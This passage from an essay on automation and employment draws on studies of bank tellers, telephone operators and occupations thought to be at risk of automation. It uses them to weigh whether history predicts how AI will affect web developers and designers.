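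Teller employment fell later. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* counts more than 340,000 remaining teller jobs, nearly 30% fewer than in 2010, and reports that job postings have dropped by almost two-thirds. The timing fits the spread of mobile banking. Only the biggest banks had apps in 2010, but about 80% of banks offered them by 2019, according to SMU's *How Mobile Tech Infrastructure Has Forever Changed Competition in Banking* (2025). The Richmond Fed reports that branch closures spiked once many depositors realised they didn't need to bank locally. Phones aren't the only cause, since it also links closures to how profitable deposits are, which depends partly on how customers respond to interest rates.

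Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, while banking apps gave customers less reason to visit them. Web developers could face both kinds of change. A tool that builds pages faster is like a cash machine and may lead businesses to order more pages. A chatbot that answers customers' questions directly is more like a banking app, because a business may then need fewer pages.

### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

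In the early 20th century, an operator connected each telephone call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Dial telephones sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange, so callers could make local connections themselves. Operators still handled long-distance calls and enquiries.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) covers 2,845 American cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched to dial service by 1940. It uses difference-in-differences to compare cities that switched with those that switched at other times or hadn't switched. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80% immediately after a switch. This count includes only white, American-born women, who held most of the jobs.

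The national total rose at first despite these losses. The telephone industry had about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, although 32% of the telephones run by AT&T, the dominant company, were on dial by then. The network was growing so fast that the cities that hadn't switched to dial needed more operators. The total fell to 153,000 by 1940.

To find out what happened to the operators themselves, Feigenbaum and Gross followed more than 27,000 of them from one census to the next. Most women changed their surnames when they married, so the economists traced them through family trees that genealogists had put online. They compared each operator with similar working women in the same neighbourhood, and compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that didn't.

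Ten years later, women who had been operators in cities that switched were eight percentage points less likely to still be in the job, about a third below the normal rate. Those who had been 26 or older were also about seven points less likely to be working at all. Across all ages, the women who still had jobs were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than those they would have held without the switch. This figure is based on the usual pay for each occupation, so it doesn't capture any cases where the women earned less than others doing the same work.

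A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities showed that, a year later, the telephone company had rehired 18 of them and 33 had found work elsewhere, including in shops and offices. Many had been unemployed in between and then earned less.

Young women who reached working age after the switch did better. The share of them working as operators fell by about 0.7 percentage points, but their employment rate hardly changed. The margin of error on the change in the employment rate was about 0.8 percentage points either way, so the employment rate alone leaves a slight possibility that none of the lost jobs were replaced.

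The growth of other occupations is more encouraging. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as waitresses rose by 0.8 and the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5. The occupations young women held paid about 1% less on average. Secretarial work grew mostly in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

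Automation hurt older telephone operators most, whereas in software employment has fallen among beginners. Young women who missed out on operator jobs found other careers, but the payroll studies of young developers don't show whether those who missed out on software jobs did the same.

### How fast occupations shrink

Michael Handel's *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022), published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, examines 27 occupations that well-known writers had cited as threatened by robots and AI. Together, these occupations grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than total employment. Jobs for interpreters and translators grew by 49% despite machine translation. Handel also found that the number of radiologists, whose job prospects the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had described as poor in 2016, rose by 30% between 2000 and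 2019.

Such collapses are unusual. Handel also followed 669 occupations from 1999 to 2018, and about 15% of them, with 9% of the jobs in 1999, shrank by at least a quarter per decade. Only 21 occupations, with 1% of the jobs, shrank by half or more per decade. The number of telephone operators had one of the steepest falls, from 50,820 to 5,160. The numbers of knitting and weaving machine operators and of prepress workers, who include typesetters, each fell by 73%.

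Handel gives several reasons why change is usually slow. People with the same job title do different work, and a machine may be suited to only some of it. Employers give workers new tasks, or wait for them to leave instead of dismissing them. A growing population also buys more. Most of the steepest falls in employment came from older technologies, such as the personal computer, whose effects took decades to appear in full.

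The study found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected the combined growth of the 27 occupations almost exactly, but had often badly underestimated how much employment in individual ones would rise or fall.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |
| Journalists | −6% | −28% |
| Fast food and counter workers | +14% | +30% |
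| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% |

The bureau attributes the fall in programmer employment mainly to companies moving the work abroad. Over the same decade, employment of software developers who build applications rose by 83%. Employment under one job title can therefore fall quickly while the wider field grows, and this may be happening with front-end developers.

Handel's employment data end before generative AI, and he describes AI-written code as often failing or needing human changes. His study is therefore good evidence about how earlier technologies spread, but not about the effects of tools that make pictures and web pages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still cited it in August 2026 to support the view that technology tends to change occupations gradually.

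### The argument from history

Many people use cases like these to predict the effects of AI. Schickling (2026), chief economist at the investment company Vanguard, cites cash machines as evidence that the outcome of automation can be less stark than people fear. The argument has three steps:

1. Most past automation has displaced tasks, not whole occupations.
2. AI is automation of this kind.
3. Most jobs will therefore last.

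The historical claim is well supported if it means only that occupations rarely disappear. Of the occupations in the 1950 census, automation had eliminated only elevator operators by 2010. But telephone operators also count as a surviving occupation, since a few thousand were still working in 2018. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) finds that the employment share of the jobs most exposed to automation fell by about 70% relative to the least exposed, assuming the reported fall of 1.2 on a logarithmic scale uses natural logarithms. An occupation can survive while most of its jobs disappear, so the survival of occupations doesn't support the conclusion about jobs.

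Critics can also object that people choose the examples after they know the outcome. Bank tellers are a reassuring example if the account stops in 2004, and telephone operators would have looked safe in 1930. Fortune (2026) lists word processing among the technologies that moved clerical workers to other duties instead of eliminating them. In Handel's figures, however, employment of word processors and typists fell by 80% between 1999 and 2018. Both can be true if many typists moved into other office jobs, but the example doesn't show that typing was a safe occupation.

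Defenders can answer that Bessen and Handel counted hundreds of occupations, not just a few convenient cases. This is a good reply for the workforce as a whole, but it is less useful to a graphic designer, who needs to know whether design will be one of the exceptions.

Later technologies can also remove jobs that earlier ones spared, as phones did with bank tellers and power looms did with handloom weavers. Growth in other occupations can more than offset these losses. Handel found that shrinking occupations lost 8.5 million jobs between 1999 and 2018, while the rest gained more than 28 million. But the people who lose the old jobs may not get equally good new ones, as happened to older telephone operators.

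A more serious objection is that AI, unlike earlier machines, improves at all of a job's tasks at once. A cash machine could never sell a loan, so tellers could move into sales. The same AI model can draw a poster, write its text and build a web page for it, and later versions may get better at all three. Designers who move from one of these tasks to another may find that AI can do that one too. New kinds of work would also help designers less if AI could do them from the start.

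Bessen accepts part of this objection. He wrote in 2018 that once machines completely replace people in an occupation, demand for the product no longer creates jobs there. He expected AI to automate only some tasks in most occupations over the next 10 or 20 years, because AI still did many other tasks badly, and he limited his analysis to that period. AI has since improved a great deal, and the best agents now complete about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

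The best reply today is that AI's progress is still uneven. Agents fail at most of those projects, and the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients. As long as a person has to do an essential part of the job, cheaper production can increase demand for that person's work. This reply will weaken if agents learn to do the remaining parts.

Slow adoption would give workers more time to adjust, but history may be a poor guide to how much time they will have. AT&T took about 60 years to convert its whole network to dial, and each exchange needed two or three years of preparation, including new equipment and telephones. A design studio can start using a new image model the day it comes out, without waiting for equipment to be installed, though it may still take years to reorganise its work around the model.
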